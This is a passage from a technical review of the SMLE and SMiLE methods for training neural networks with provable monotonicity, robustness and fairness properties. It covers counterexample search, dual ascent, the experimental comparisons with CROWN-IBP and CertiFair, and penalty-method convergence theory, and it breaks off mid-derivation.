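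Correcting the outputs guarantees the property but requires running a solver for every prediction. On the classification benchmark, this made prediction up to 8,192 (2¹³) times slower than with an ordinary network. SMLE was about twice as slow as an ordinary network, because it also has to evaluate the bounds and clip. Francobaldi and Lombardi measured each competing method's weakness on the benchmark where that weakness mattered most. When the property consists of a few linear inequalities, correcting an output takes much less computation, so the case for SMLE is weaker.

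SMLE's accuracy was close to that of its competitors in most cases and higher on some classification tasks. On the time series, every method explained more than 95% of the variance on average. Replacing constant bounds with more elaborate linear ones made little difference. The score rose from 0.814 to 0.819 on the synthetic tasks (1 is a perfect score) and fell from 0.958 to 0.953 on the time series.

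Two details of the set-up helped SMLE. In the main comparison, it was itself trained on relabelled data, so it started closer to satisfying the property. According to Francobaldi's thesis, the synthetic networks also had a selector that checks whether Q(x) holds. If Q(x) is false, the network skips the clipping and uses a second output layer, so repairs cannot affect inputs outside the property's scope. The selector works only if the network can evaluate Q at prediction time.

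The experiments were also small. Francobaldi and Lombardi ran them on a computer with an Apple M3 Pro chip and trained each method once for each task and property, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The standard time-series backbone had 288 ReLUs, about as many as an ACAS Xu network. The design makes the search independent of the backbone's size, but it does not guarantee that a much larger network would remain accurate with clipping, and these benchmarks did not test that.

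### Convergence, tolerances and rounding

Nothing guarantees that the next network will also reach zero violation. Francobaldi and Lombardi state that they have not analysed the loop's convergence in detail, and they cap the number of rounds to limit computation. If the loop reaches this cap, the network has no guarantee. The solver may still supply an upper bound on the largest remaining violation, and the algorithm in Francobaldi's thesis returns this bound with the weights. For some uses, it may be enough to know that an output never exceeds its limit by more than, say, 0.05.

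A proof from a solver also depends on the solver's tolerance. Numerical solvers count a constraint as satisfied if it fails by less than a small ε, such as one millionth. This matters for SMLE because the projection places outputs exactly on the boundary of the property. Francobaldi and Lombardi therefore give versions of both programs in which the tolerance can only make SMLE stricter.

The projection replaces each limit r with r − ε, so the solver can miss the tightened limit by ε and still satisfy the original one. If ε were 0.001 in the running example, the repair would use a target output of 0.999 and give b = −0.2002 and w = 0.5996. The box constraints in the search need no correction, because the tolerance there lets the solver consider vectors slightly outside the box. The solver may report a few more false counterexamples as a result, but the tolerance does not make it overlook a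 real one.

For the linear properties, the experiments gave consistent results without the tightened limits. Francobaldi and Lombardi conjecture that the slightly enlarged search compensated for the small errors of the projection. For exclusive labels, tightening the limits was crucial. The program uses a variable I, which should be 0 or 1, to represent whether a label is predicted. The constraint y ≤ M·I, where M is a large constant, should keep the label's score y from being positive when I is 0. But if the solver accepts 0.000001 as 0 and M is 1,000, the score can be as high as 0.001, and the classifier then predicts a label that the solver treated as absent. Subtracting εM from the right-hand side prevents this.

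Francobaldi and Lombardi leave floating-point error to future work. Computers round the result of almost every arithmetic operation, so the network in use can give a slightly different output from the one the solver's equations give. Rounding in the backbone cannot break SMLE's guarantee, because the network clips whatever number the backbone produces. Only errors in the bounds and the output layer matter, and computing these takes few operations when both are simple. A margin larger than the greatest possible error would cover them, but someone would have to calculate that error for the hardware and number format in use.

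## SMiLE: dual ascent on abstracted counterexamples

SMiLE extends SMLE to relational properties, which compare a network's outputs on two inputs. Francobaldi and colleagues kept SMLE's architecture and still searched the boxes instead of the backbone. But SMLE's training method proved "entirely inadequate" for relational properties, even after straightforward adaptations, so they replaced its exact projection of the output layer with gradient steps that also move the bounds. They also changed how the method stores counterexamples to make these steps work.

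The full method has three phases. Pretraining prepares the bounds, training lowers the prediction error and the violation together, and posttraining alternates search and projection until the search proves the property or the method reaches its round limit.

Francobaldi and colleagues formulate SMiLE for networks with one output and for properties of the form

if every coordinate of x′ − x″ lies within given limits, then f(x′) − f(x″) lies within given limits.

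Different limits give three familiar properties:

| Property | Pairs of inputs it compares | Requirement on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | No coordinate differs by more than δ | They differ by at most ε |
| Fairness | Only a protected feature, such as race, may differ | They differ by at most ε |
| Monotonicity | x′ ≤ x″ in the chosen features, all others equal | f(x′) ≤ f(x″) |

For a classifier, the output here is the score whose sign determines the class. All three properties are global, so they cover every such pair in the input region, including pairs unlike anything in the training data.

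### Why moving the output layer is not enough

A backbone normally maps two nearly identical images to nearly identical embeddings, but the box search requires only that z̄′ lie in the box for x′ and z̄″ in the box for x″. The solver can therefore choose the two embeddings independently.

To make the outputs as different as possible, the solver picks opposite corners. Where an output weight wᵢ is positive, z̄′ takes the upper bound uᵢ and z̄″ the lower bound lᵢ. Where wᵢ is negative, they swap. If the two inputs have the same box, the outputs then differ by

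the sum over all coordinates of |wᵢ|·(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The embeddings in the SMiLE experiments have eight coordinates. Suppose each box side has length 1 and each weight is 1, so the outputs can differ by 8. If the property allows a difference of only 0.4 and the projection can change only the output layer, all eight weights must shrink to 0.05. The network then satisfies the property because its output hardly depends on the embedding.

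The two inputs can even be identical, since all three properties in the table allow x′ = x″. A network gives only one output for each input, so such a counterexample is always false. But the solver can still choose two different embeddings from the same box, so the search can prove the property only if the output varies by at most ε within every box. For monotonicity this limit is zero, so the output would have to be constant over each box. Francobaldi's thesis therefore adds a small tolerance and requires f(x′) ≤ f(x″) + ε.

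Ordinary training makes the problem worse by pushing the bounds apart. The projection therefore has to narrow the boxes as well as change the output layer, which makes it much harder to solve exactly. The constraints are no longer linear, because they contain products such as wᵢuᵢ in which both factors are unknown. Clipping adds binary variables, and bounds that are themselves small networks add more. In preliminary experiments reported in the thesis, this joint projection was intractable to solve to optimality, so SMiLE approximates it with gradient steps.

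### The generator and its doubling timeout

The generator is the part of SMiLE that searches for counterexamples. It solves a mixed-integer program whose unknowns include the two inputs, their two embeddings and the violation γ, which it maximises. If the outputs y′ and y″ may differ by at most ε, two constraints define the violation:

γ ≤ y′ − y″ − ε + M·b

γ ≤ y″ − y′ − ε + M·(1 − b)

M is a large constant and b is either 0 or 1. With b = 0, the first constraint limits γ, and M makes the second irrelevant. With b = 1, the roles are reversed. The solver can therefore pick the direction in which the violation is larger. If y′ = 0.5, y″ = −0.5 and ε = 0.4, setting b = 0 allows γ = 0.6.

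The program also requires γ to be positive. If the program has no solution, no pair of embeddings in the boxes violates the property, so the network satisfies it. A property is therefore proved in SMiLE when the solver reports that this program is infeasible.

Other verifiers for relational properties place two copies of the whole network in one search problem. SMiLE duplicates only the bounds and the output layer. The saving depends on the bounds. In the architecture Francobaldi and colleagues used for fairness, two copies of the backbone would contain 128 ReLUs, while two copies of the bounds contain 16. For monotonicity, the reduction is from 320 to 128, which is proportionally much smaller. For robustness, the backbone is a deep convolutional network and the bounds are linear, so the search contains no ReLUs.

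Even this smaller program can take too long to solve to optimality at every call, as SMLE did. Repair does not need the worst counterexample each time, but a proof needs a complete search at least once. The generator handles both needs with a timeout that doubles:

1. Run the solver for a time t.
2. If it has found a counterexample or proved that none exists, stop.
3. Otherwise, double t and resume the search.
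4. Give up after a fixed number of rounds.

In the thesis's monotonicity and robustness experiments, t starts at 2 seconds and the generator has eight rounds. If each limit counts only new search time, one call can last up to 510 seconds.

Stopping early can produce weak counterexamples, which can affect how many rounds of repair the method needs. It does not affect soundness, because the method never treats a failure to find a counterexample in time as a proof. Francobaldi and colleagues state in their appendix that posttraining retains optimal counterexamples, but their pseudocode calls the generator with the same timeout in both phases.

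### Storing which bound each coordinate touches

A small example shows why SMiLE cannot store a counterexample just as numbers. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate z with constant bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, and the output is wz with w = 1. The property allows two outputs to differ by at most 0.4. The generator returns z̄′ = 0.5 and z̄″ = −0.5, so the outputs differ by 1 and the violation is 0.6.

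With these numbers fixed, the violation is 0.5w + 0.5w − 0.4, which depends only on w, so its gradient doesn't show how to move the bounds. A tiny movement of the bounds would also count as a repair. If they shrink to ±0.499, both stored embeddings lie outside the box and the counterexample is no longer valid. The generator would then find a new counterexample at the new corners, with a violation of 0.598. Francobaldi and colleagues point out that this would make generator calls very frequent and training impractically long.

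Their solution is to store an abstracted counterexample, which consists of the two inputs and a record of which bound each embedding coordinate touches. A routine called CEProp turns this record into outputs:

1. For each coordinate of the embedding, check whether it equals the lower bound. If it does not, treat it as touching the upper bound.
2. Compute the current bounds at the stored input, and set each coordinate to the bound it touches.
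3. Apply the current output layer.

In the example, the violation becomes wu − wl − 0.4, where u and l are the current bounds. Its derivatives with respect to w, u and l are u − l, w and −w, respectively. Gradient descent can now lower the violation by reducing w, lowering u or raising l. If the bounds shrink to ±0.499, CEProp uses those values, and the counterexample remains unresolved until the output difference falls to 0.4.

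When the bounds are models instead of constants, these derivatives propagate to the models' weights. Narrowing the box at the two stored inputs then also changes it at other inputs, which may remove several violations at once or clip useful embeddings.

When the bounds move, the exact joint projection in Francobaldi's thesis clips the stored embeddings to the new box. This adjusts embeddings that fall outside a shrinking box but leaves them unchanged when the box grows. If the lower bound falls to −0.6, the clipped embedding stays at −0.5, while CEProp moves it to −0.6. The accuracy loss often makes boxes grow during training by pushing the bounds apart.

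The record of touched bounds describes a counterexample completely only if the embeddings lie at corners. Francobaldi and colleagues justify this assumption by the linearity of the output layer, which puts every locally optimal counterexample at a corner. But a solver that stops at its timeout might return a point that is not at a corner. Suppose it returned z̄′ = 0.5 and z̄″ = −0.3, with a violation of 0.4. Since −0.3 is not the lower bound, CEProp would replace it with the upper bound, making both outputs 0.5 and the violation zero. SMiLE would then treat a real violation as resolved until another search found it again. Choosing each bound by the sign of the output weight would avoid this, because it always selects opposite corners.

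### The projector, line by line

The projector receives one abstracted counterexample and changes the network until the violation is gone, while trying to keep the change small. It leaves the backbone alone and uses no training data. Its pseudocode runs as follows:

1. Save the current weights of the bounds and the output layer as a reference, and set the multiplier λ to zero.
2. Compute the two outputs with CEProp.
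3. Compute D, the squared distance between the current weights and the reference.
4. Compute the violation V, which is zero if the output difference is within its limits.
5. Form the loss D + λV.
6. Primal step: change the weights of the bounds and the output layer by one gradient step that lowers the loss.
7. Dual step: increase λ by the dual rate times V.
8. Repeat from line 2 for a set number of steps, then return the weights.

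Take the example above, with plain gradient steps, a primal rate of 0.1 and a dual rate of 1. In the first step, D and λ are both zero and have no effect on the weights. The dual step then raises λ to 0.6, the size of the violation.

In the second step, the derivatives of the violation are 1 for w, 1 for u and −1 for l. Multiplying them by λ and the primal rate gives a change of 0.06 for each. The weight falls to 0.94 and the bounds move to ±0.44, so the output difference is 0.94 × 0.88 ≈ 0.827 and the violation is 0.427. The pseudocode computes the loss only once per step, before the weights change, so the second dual step adds the old violation of 0.6 and raises λ to 1.2.

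| Step | λ in the primal step | w afterwards | Bounds afterwards | Output difference | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ±0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.94 | ±0.44 | 0.827 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.846 | ±0.339 | 0.574 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 1.627 | 0.767 | ±0.234 | 0.358 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.801 | 0.813 | ±0.287 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 1.801 | 0.747 | ±0.183 | 0.274 | 0 |

The violation disappears after step 4, so in step 5 the penalty is zero and the distance term pulls the weights back towards the reference, which makes them violate the property again. Step 6 then overshoots in the other direction. The projector does not check the result before it returns, so a call that ended after step 5 would return weights that still violate the property at the counterexample it was meant to remove, and the generator would have to find that violation in the next round. The experiments trained the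 networks with Adam, which rescales each gradient step, so a real run would follow a different path.

Moving the bounds along with w allows a smaller change overall. If only w changes, the exact projection sets w = 0.4, at a squared distance of 0.36. If all three numbers change, it sets w to about 0.854 and the bounds to about ±0.234, at a squared distance of about 0.163. The gradient steps do not reach this optimum exactly. The squared distance is 0.196 after step 4, about a fifth more than necessary, and 0.265 after step 6.

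The two exact repairs also give different functions, although both limit the output to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. With w = 0.4, the network responds weakly to every embedding, while the joint repair passes small embeddings through almost at full strength and clips the large ones. The joint repair therefore preserves much more of the original behaviour if the backbone usually produces values near zero. If the values are usually near 0.5 or −0.5, most embeddings are clipped to a bound, and the output can no longer distinguish between those of the same sign. The squared distance between weights does not measure this effect because the projector does not use the data.

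Constant bounds also make the example stricter than it looks. They give every input the same box, so a limit on how much the outputs for two nearby inputs can differ becomes a limit on the network's whole output range. Bounds that depend on the input avoid this because the box can move with the input. All the SMiLE experiments on relational properties used input-dependent bounds.

### A multiplier that never falls

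The violation V is a hinge, which is never negative and is zero whenever the property holds, so λ cannot fall within a call. After step 4 of the example, the output difference is 0.042 below its limit, so a textbook dual step would subtract 0.042 from λ.

The scheme therefore works as a proportional penalty with a growing weight. In the example, this penalty becomes exact at a weight of about 0.62, but λ reaches 1.2 after two steps and 1.8 after four. The excess does not move the minimum, but it makes the gradient steps larger while there is a violation. With a fixed primal rate, the network weights jump further past the boundary, as in step 6.

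This scheme avoids the repeated training runs that SpecRepair's doubling needs, but progress can be slow near the boundary. With a dual rate of 1, a remaining violation of 0.001 adds only 0.001 to λ per step.

Every call to the projector starts with λ = 0, which discards any excess from the previous call. Each call also saves a new reference, so nothing pulls the weights back towards the original trained network. As in SMLE, the total change over many calls can therefore exceed what a single projection would need.

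The training phase sets λ to zero only at the start and keeps its value when one counterexample replaces another. In a textbook Lagrangian, each constraint has its own multiplier. Here, a mild counterexample found late in training is weighted by the λ that earlier, severe ones built up, so it has more influence relative to accuracy than it would with its own multiplier.

The dual step changes the multiplier of the property violation, as is clear from Francobaldi and colleagues' explanation elsewhere and the explicit update in Francobaldi's thesis. In the paper's description of the step, they mistakenly name the multiplier of the box penalty, which is fixed.

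### Pretraining: keeping the bounds in order

Pretraining is meant to stop the lower bound from rising above the upper bound. When the bounds cross, clipping returns the lower bound, so the clipped network's accuracy loss sends no gradient through that coordinate to the backbone or the upper bound. Francobaldi and colleagues call the result "catastrophic training failure" and report that it occurred regularly in preliminary experiments with SMLE's simpler pretraining.

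Moving the bounds increases this danger. Ordinary training can leave the box wide at some inputs and narrow at others. Gradient steps that narrow a wide part of the box to remove a violation also change the bounds elsewhere, which can cross where the box is already narrow. Pretraining is therefore meant to make the boxes more uniform first.

SMiLE's loss measures accuracy along four routes through the network: the full network with clipping, the backbone without clipping, the lower bounds alone and the upper bounds alone. In the last two cases, the output layer receives the bounds in place of the embedding. Each bound model therefore has to learn to predict reasonably well by itself, which discourages it from drifting far from the backbone.

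A further term penalises embeddings outside their box. For one coordinate it is

max(0, z − u) + max(0, l − z).

This term also penalises crossed bounds, although it never compares l with u directly. If l = 0.3, u = 0.1 and z = 0.2, both parts equal 0.1 and the total is 0.2, which is l − u. Any other value of z gives a total at least as large, so changing the backbone's embedding cannot remove the penalty. The gradient of this term can still repair crossed bounds when the accuracy loss cannot.

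Pretraining lasted as many passes through the data as the main training in the robustness experiments (20 each) and the fairness experiments (50 each). For monotonicity, Francobaldi and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 passes of pretraining, with early stopping, before 100 passes of main training.

### Training and posttraining

The training phase starts with one call to the generator. Before each gradient step, the method uses CEProp to check whether the stored counterexample still violates the property, and calls the generator again only if it does not. The loss is the sum of the prediction error, the penalty for embeddings outside their box, and λ times the violation. The primal step updates all the network's weights, and the dual step updates λ.

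The violation depends only on the bounds and the output layer, so its gradient with respect to the backbone is zero. The backbone adapts indirectly, through the prediction error of the clipped network and the penalty for leaving the box. When the bounds tighten, the backbone can therefore learn to place useful information inside them, which is impossible in posttraining because the backbone is frozen.

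In SMLE, each gradient step and the projection after it could partly undo each other, so the weights zigzagged. Francobaldi and colleagues report that the combined loss reduces the zigzagging and needs far fewer generator calls, though they give no counts. SMiLE stores one counterexample at a time, whereas SpecRepair keeps every one it finds. A later gradient step in SMiLE can therefore bring back an earlier violation, which won't affect the loss until the generator finds it again.

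Training usually ends with some violations left, because accuracy and the property favor different weights. According to Francobaldi and colleagues, these violations are typically modest. Posttraining then drops the prediction error from the objective and alternates between the generator and the projector.

A one-dimensional network that learns the function x³ illustrates the three phases. For inputs at most 0.1 apart, the property limits the change in output to half the largest change in x³. After pretraining, the backbone and both bounds follow similar curves. During training, the box expands, which lets the backbone fit x³ more closely where the function is flat enough to satisfy the property. Posttraining tightens the box again to remove the remaining violations.

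If the generator proves that no counterexample exists, posttraining stops and returns a violation bound of zero. This happened for every SMiLE network in the experiments.

If posttraining reaches its round limit first, the algorithm returns the solver's last upper bound on the violation, as SMLE's does. Francobaldi and colleagues describe this as a partial certification. However, in the pseudocode the last projection comes after the last search, so the bound applies to the weights before that projection. Changing the weights to remove one violation could have increased another. One more call to the generator would give a valid bound for the final network.

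### Applying SMiLE to an existing network

SMiLE cannot directly repair an ordinary trained network, which has no bounds or clipping. The user must first separate the output layer from the backbone, add the two bound models and clip the embedding between them. The SMiLE experiments train the complete architecture from the start, so they do not test the repair of a finished network.

Choosing the initial bounds then involves a trade-off. If every embedding lies inside its box, clipping does not change the network's outputs. Very wide bounds achieve this easily but create large violations. With bounds of ±50 in the example, the outputs could differ by 100 instead of 1, and the projector would have to change the weights much more. Narrow bounds make the violation smaller but may clip embeddings and so change the network's predictions before the repair begins.

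Although the projector needs no data, finding bounds that are both narrow and harmless requires sample inputs on which to observe the backbone. The final proof also covers only the modified network, so the bounds and the clipping have to remain in place when the network is used. Without them, the output layer could receive embeddings that the search never considered.

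## SMiLE tested on monotonicity, robustness and fairness

To test SMiLE, Francobaldi and colleagues trained 39 networks: nine with a monotonicity property, 15 with a robustness property and 15 with a fairness property. For all 39, posttraining ended with a proof that the property holds. The loss of accuracy varied and was large for robustness.

### Monotonicity

In the first test, the networks had to learn a function without their output ever decreasing. The nine target functions are

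y = x + α·sin(ωx), with α = 2, 3 or 4 and ω = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

The slope is 1 + αω·cos(ωx), so a target can decrease only if αω is greater than 1. Eight of the nine targets meet this condition. The ninth, with α = 2 and ω = 0.4, always increases, so it already satisfies the property. Francobaldi's thesis replaces the frequency 0.4 with 1.0, which makes all nine targets conflict with the property. In the thesis, each network had 800 training points and 200 test points, with x between −10 and 10.

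The networks followed the targets where these rise and flattened out where they fall. They explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the results given in the paper, and 91% to 99% in those given in the thesis. No monotonic network can score 100% on a target that falls. Francobaldi and colleagues do not report the best score a non-decreasing curve could reach, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the method. They also did not compare SMiLE with another method in this test, although some architectures guarantee monotonicity by restricting the weights.

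The proofs allow the output to decrease by up to ε, the small tolerance described in the previous section. These decreases cannot add up to more than ε, because the property covers every pair of inputs, however far apart.

### A defence against attacks

For the robustness test, the networks classified MNIST images by whether they show the digit zero. Each network outputs a single logit, a score that means "zero" if positive and "not zero" otherwise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The property requires that if no pixel changes by more than δ, the logit changes by at most ε. The 15 networks cover every combination of five values of δ and three of ε (0.75, 1 and 1.25).

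The property limits the logit, so the class can still change where the logit is near zero. Requiring that small changes never affect the class would be simpler, but too strict over the whole input space. Any image can be turned into any other through a series of small changes, so all images would need to have the same class.

This limit provides a defence against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. Suppose ε = 1 and the network gives an image a logit of 2.3. If an attacker made this image by changing each pixel of an original by at most δ, the original's logit was at least 1.3, so the network would have put it in the same class. If the image's logit is instead 0.4, the original's logit could have been as low as −0.6, and the attack may have changed the class. The defence therefore certifies an answer if the logit is outside the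 range from −ε to ε, and flags the image otherwise.

The check is a single comparison and needs no solver. A certified answer may still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original image too, and an image can be flagged even if no one has attacked it.

### Results against CROWN-IBP

The main competitor was CROWN-IBP, which *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced. It computes limits on the network's outputs for inputs near each training image and adds the worst loss these limits allow to the training loss. Francobaldi and colleagues also trained an unconstrained network and tested all the networks on the first 1,000 test images.

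They measured accuracy on clean images, accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack, and verified accuracy, which is the share of images whose answer is both correct and certified. All figures below are percentages, and those for SMiLE are averages over the three values of ε.

| δ | Unconstrained, attacked | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, verified | SMiLE, clean | SMiLE, attacked | SMiLE, verified |
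|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.50 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 98.80 | 98.47 | 97.57 |
| 0.025 | 98.40 | 99.80 | 99.60 | 98.60 | 97.90 | 96.37 |
| 0.050 | 90.40 | 99.70 | 99.20 | 97.87 | 96.07 | 94.33 |
| 0.075 | 75.70 | 99.60 | 99.20 | 97.07 | 94.20 | 92.37 |
| 0.100 | 66.80 | 99.60 | 99.00 | 95.87 | 92.17 | 90.57 |

The unconstrained network classified 99.6% of clean images correctly, but none of its answers could be certified. It was still more accurate than SMiLE under the two weakest attacks, but at δ = 0.1 SMiLE was about 25 percentage points more accurate under attack. CROWN-IBP did better than SMiLE on every measure. At δ = 0.1, it misclassified 0.4% of clean images, compared with 4.13% for SMiLE.

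These percentages overstate how well the defence works, because only about one MNIST digit in ten is a zero. A program that always answered "not zero" would be right about 90% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. SMiLE's verified accuracy at δ = 0.1 is about the same, though its clean accuracy is clearly higher. The networks had therefore learned to recognise many zeros, but the defence could certify few of those answers without flagging other correct ones.

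At δ = 0.1, the thesis reports that raising ε from 0.75 to 1.25 increased clean accuracy from 94.4% to 97.2% but left verified accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.8% and 90.6% respectively. A larger ε lets the logit vary more, but it also widens the range that the defence flags. For example, doubling the output layer's weights and offset doubles both the logits and the ε that the network satisfies, so the defence certifies the same images.

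SMiLE took 7,717 seconds to train on average, compared with 14,138 for CROWN-IBP and 136 for the unconstrained network. It predicted and certified the test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.20. If these times cover the same 1,000 images, CROWN-IBP took about 11 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for many uses.

### Why the comparison is uneven

SMiLE's property covers every pair of similar inputs, including random noise that the network would never need to classify. CROWN-IBP trains for robustness only around the training images, so its network can behave erratically elsewhere. CROWN-IBP certifies each new image separately by computing limits on the network's outputs for nearby inputs. In the thesis, Francobaldi expects this difference to reduce SMiLE's accuracy and speed up its defence, and the results match.

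CROWN-IBP's weaker guarantee is enough for someone who only needs certified answers on images of digits, and its higher accuracy matters more for that use. CROWN-IBP also works on harder tasks. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports a network that distinguishes all ten digits, trained with perturbations of up to 0.4. The network misclassified 1.82% of clean images and had a verified error of 7.02%, lower than SMiLE's 9.43% for two classes at δ = 0.1.

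### What the backbone can contribute

SMiLE's guarantee also limits how much the backbone can affect the output, because the output can vary by at most ε within each box. At one corner of the box, every embedding coordinate equals its lower bound. In the MNIST networks, the bounds and the output layer are both linear, so applying the output layer to the lower bounds gives a linear classifier. The full network's logit is always within ε of this classifier's.

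In the earlier example with ε = 1, if the full network's logit is 2.3, the linear classifier's is at least 1.3, so both give the same class. The same is true of every answer the defence certifies, so the backbone can change the class only for images the defence flags.

The linear classifier also withstands the same attacks. The property compares any point in one image's box with any point in the other's, so the linear logit of every image within δ of the certified one is also at least 1.3. A linear classifier taken from the trained network would therefore have at least SMiLE's verified accuracy, and a simple formula could certify it. The experiments did not include this comparison. The MNIST results show that SMiLE can prove a property of a network with a convolutional backbone, but they give no evidence that the backbone improves the certified answers.

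Bounds that are small networks give the backbone more room, though how much it can add still depends on ε. In the fairness tests, each bound model has four ReLUs, so the output must stay within ε of a four-ReLU network. In the monotonicity tests, each bound model has 32.

### Fairness

For the fairness property, with race as the protected feature, Francobaldi and colleagues trained five networks on each of three datasets, one for each tolerance ε:

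| Dataset | Prediction | Records | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | 3,168 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Law | Whether a law school will admit a candidate | 67,578 | 1 to 5 |
| Crime | A community's rate of violent crime | 1,198 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

For Compas and Law, the race feature records whether the person is Caucasian, and the tolerance applies to the logit. For Crime, the feature records whether more than 6% of the community is non-Caucasian.

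Francobaldi and colleagues compared SMiLE with CertiFair (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022), a method designed for fairness properties. They switched the race feature of every test record and measured the largest resulting change in the output. On all three datasets, this change was smaller for SMiLE than for an unconstrained network. SMiLE was also more accurate than CertiFair, generally with an equal or smaller change.

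The results appear only as plots. On Compas, the accuracies are around 65% and differ by a few percentage points. The Compas test set contains about 950 people, so two percentage points correspond to about 19 people. With one network per setting and no significance tests, a gap of this size could be due to chance.

CertiFair's loss may explain part of its lower accuracy. Khedr and Shoukry want to limit the output difference between similar people, but the limit they compute covers all pairs of people, including those who differ in every feature. Reducing it to zero would make the network's output constant. SMiLE's search covers only pairs that differ in race, so its penalty does not directly reduce the network's use of other features.

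CertiFair's training gives no guarantees, but Khedr and Shoukry also built a sound and complete verifier to run afterwards, so Francobaldi and colleagues are only partly right that CertiFair lacks guarantees. The verifier checks a stricter property, that changing race never changes the class. Khedr and Shoukry divided the input space by the values of the categorical features and measured the share of parts the verifier could certify. On Compas, training with the loss over all pairs raised this share from 47% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.1%. On Law, the share rose only from 34% to 70%. CertiFair can therefore end with a full proof, but it has no repair step for cases where the verifier still finds counterexamples.

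SMiLE proved its property on Law for every tolerance, but the loosest, ε = 5, guarantees little. It allows a change of race to move the logit from −2.5 to 2.5, which raises the predicted probability of admission from about 8% to 92%. Even a small ε allows the class to change if the logit is near zero. The rejection defence would work here too, since changing race cannot change a decision whose logit is outside the range from −ε to ε.

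Leaving race out of the network's inputs would also satisfy this property, and is much simpler. Both members of every pair would then get identical outputs, so ε would be zero and no search would be necessary. Khedr and Shoukry object that removing race does not prevent discrimination, because other features can reveal race. But the property has the same weakness, because it compares only people whose other features are identical. Francobaldi and colleagues did not test a network without race, so the experiment does not show whether SMiLE offers any advantage over removing that input.

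### Scale and missing ablations

The networks were small enough for Francobaldi and colleagues to run every experiment on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. The architecture they list for MNIST implies a backbone of about 19,000 weights. Larger backbones usually produce larger embeddings, but all the coordinates together could still vary the output by at most ε within a box. If coordinates contribute equally, each of the eight used here can add up to ε/8, while each of 512 could add only ε/512. Nobody has measured how this affects accuracy. A classifier for ten digits would also need a property that limits several scores at once.

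The experiments do not separate the effects of SMiLE's components. The ablation studies in Francobaldi's thesis cover only trace properties, so it is unknown how much the abstracted counterexamples contribute for relational properties. A direct test would train the same networks with counterexamples stored as fixed numbers, then compare the number of generator calls and the final accuracy. Similar tests could replace the growing multiplier with a fixed penalty weight, or omit posttraining to see how many networks already satisfy their property.

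## Convergence of the gradient steps on weights and multipliers

Francobaldi and colleagues argue in one sentence that results on classical penalty methods ensure that SMiLE's alternating steps on the weights and the multiplier converge to a local optimum as the number of steps grows. They cite no theorem and list no conditions. Such theorems exist, but SMiLE's steps only partly meet their conditions, and their guarantees differ.

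Write the problem as minimising J(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0, where g is the signed violation, which is negative when there is slack. Three claims about a method for this problem are easy to confuse:

- Convergence: the weights and the multiplier settle down as the steps continue.
- Strong duality: the dual optimum equals the constrained optimum.
- Feasibility: the final weights satisfy g(θ) ≤ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, let d(λ) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian J(θ) + λg(θ) over all weights θ. The dual optimum is the highest value of d(λ) over all λ ≥ 0. d(λ) never exceeds the constrained optimum, because λg(θ) is zero or negative wherever the constraint holds. In the first section's example, which minimises (θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, the Lagrangian is lowest at θ = 2 − λ/2, so d(λ) = λ − λ²/4. The dual optimum is therefore 1, at λ = 2, which equals the constrained optimum, (1 − 2)²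 = 1.

Each claim can hold without the others. Gradient steps on a quadratic penalty with a fixed weight can converge to a point that violates the constraint. For the problem "minimise x subject to x ≥ 0", the primal and dual optimal values are both zero, but with very small gradient steps on the Lagrangian x − λx, x and λ circle the solution without approaching it. A network with a constant, harmless output can satisfy the constraint and still be far from optimal.

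### What the classical theorems require

The oldest result concerns the quadratic penalty. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming*, one repeatedly minimises J plus c/2 times the squared violation, increasing c without limit. If each minimisation finds a global minimum, every limit point of the resulting sequence solves the constrained problem.

The penalty is zero at the true solution θ*, so the lowest penalised loss is at most J(θ*). At the minimum for a given c, the penalty is therefore at most J(θ*) minus the value of J there. If J is bounded below, this difference stays bounded as c grows, so the violation must shrink to zero. The argument doesn't need convexity, but it requires global minima, which nobody knows how to guarantee for a neural network. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, write that in practice weak penalties leave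 violations, while strong ones satisfy the constraints quickly but trap the search in a poor local minimum.

The threshold from the first section's example holds for convex problems in general when the penalty is the proportional penalty μ·max(0, g), also called the hinge penalty. If λ* is the multiplier at the solution, every μ above λ* gives exactly the constrained minimisers. With several constraints, μ must exceed the largest multiplier. This follows because J + λ*g is at least J(θ*) everywhere, and replacing λ*g with μ·max(0, g) can only raise it. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* derives the standard optimality conditions from such penalties.

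Without convexity, the corresponding theorem is local. Under suitable conditions on slopes and curvature, a strict local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised loss. Both versions concern where the minimum lies, and neither guarantees that gradient steps will reach it.

*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the textbook form of dual ascent, with a full minimisation before every dual step. The dual function d(λ) is always concave, so the ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. If the problem is convex and some point strictly satisfies the constraint, strong duality also holds, and a suitable dual rate η then leads to the dual optimum.

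Even so, the weights may not approach a solution. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, point out that ordinary dual methods may need to average or randomise over their iterates even in convex problems. For example, in the problem "minimise x subject to x ≥ 0", the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ = 1 is zero for every x, so the multiplier does not determine the solution.

### A multiplier that drives the weights away

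Consider the problem

minimise −x² subject to x = 0.

The problem of minimizing −x² subject to x = 0 has only one feasible point, so its optimum is zero. Its Lagrangian, −x² + λx, is unbounded below in x for every λ, so the dual optimum is minus infinity.

Gradient steps also fail. If the steps are very small, descent on x and ascent on λ follow the equations

x′ = 2x − λ and λ′ = x,

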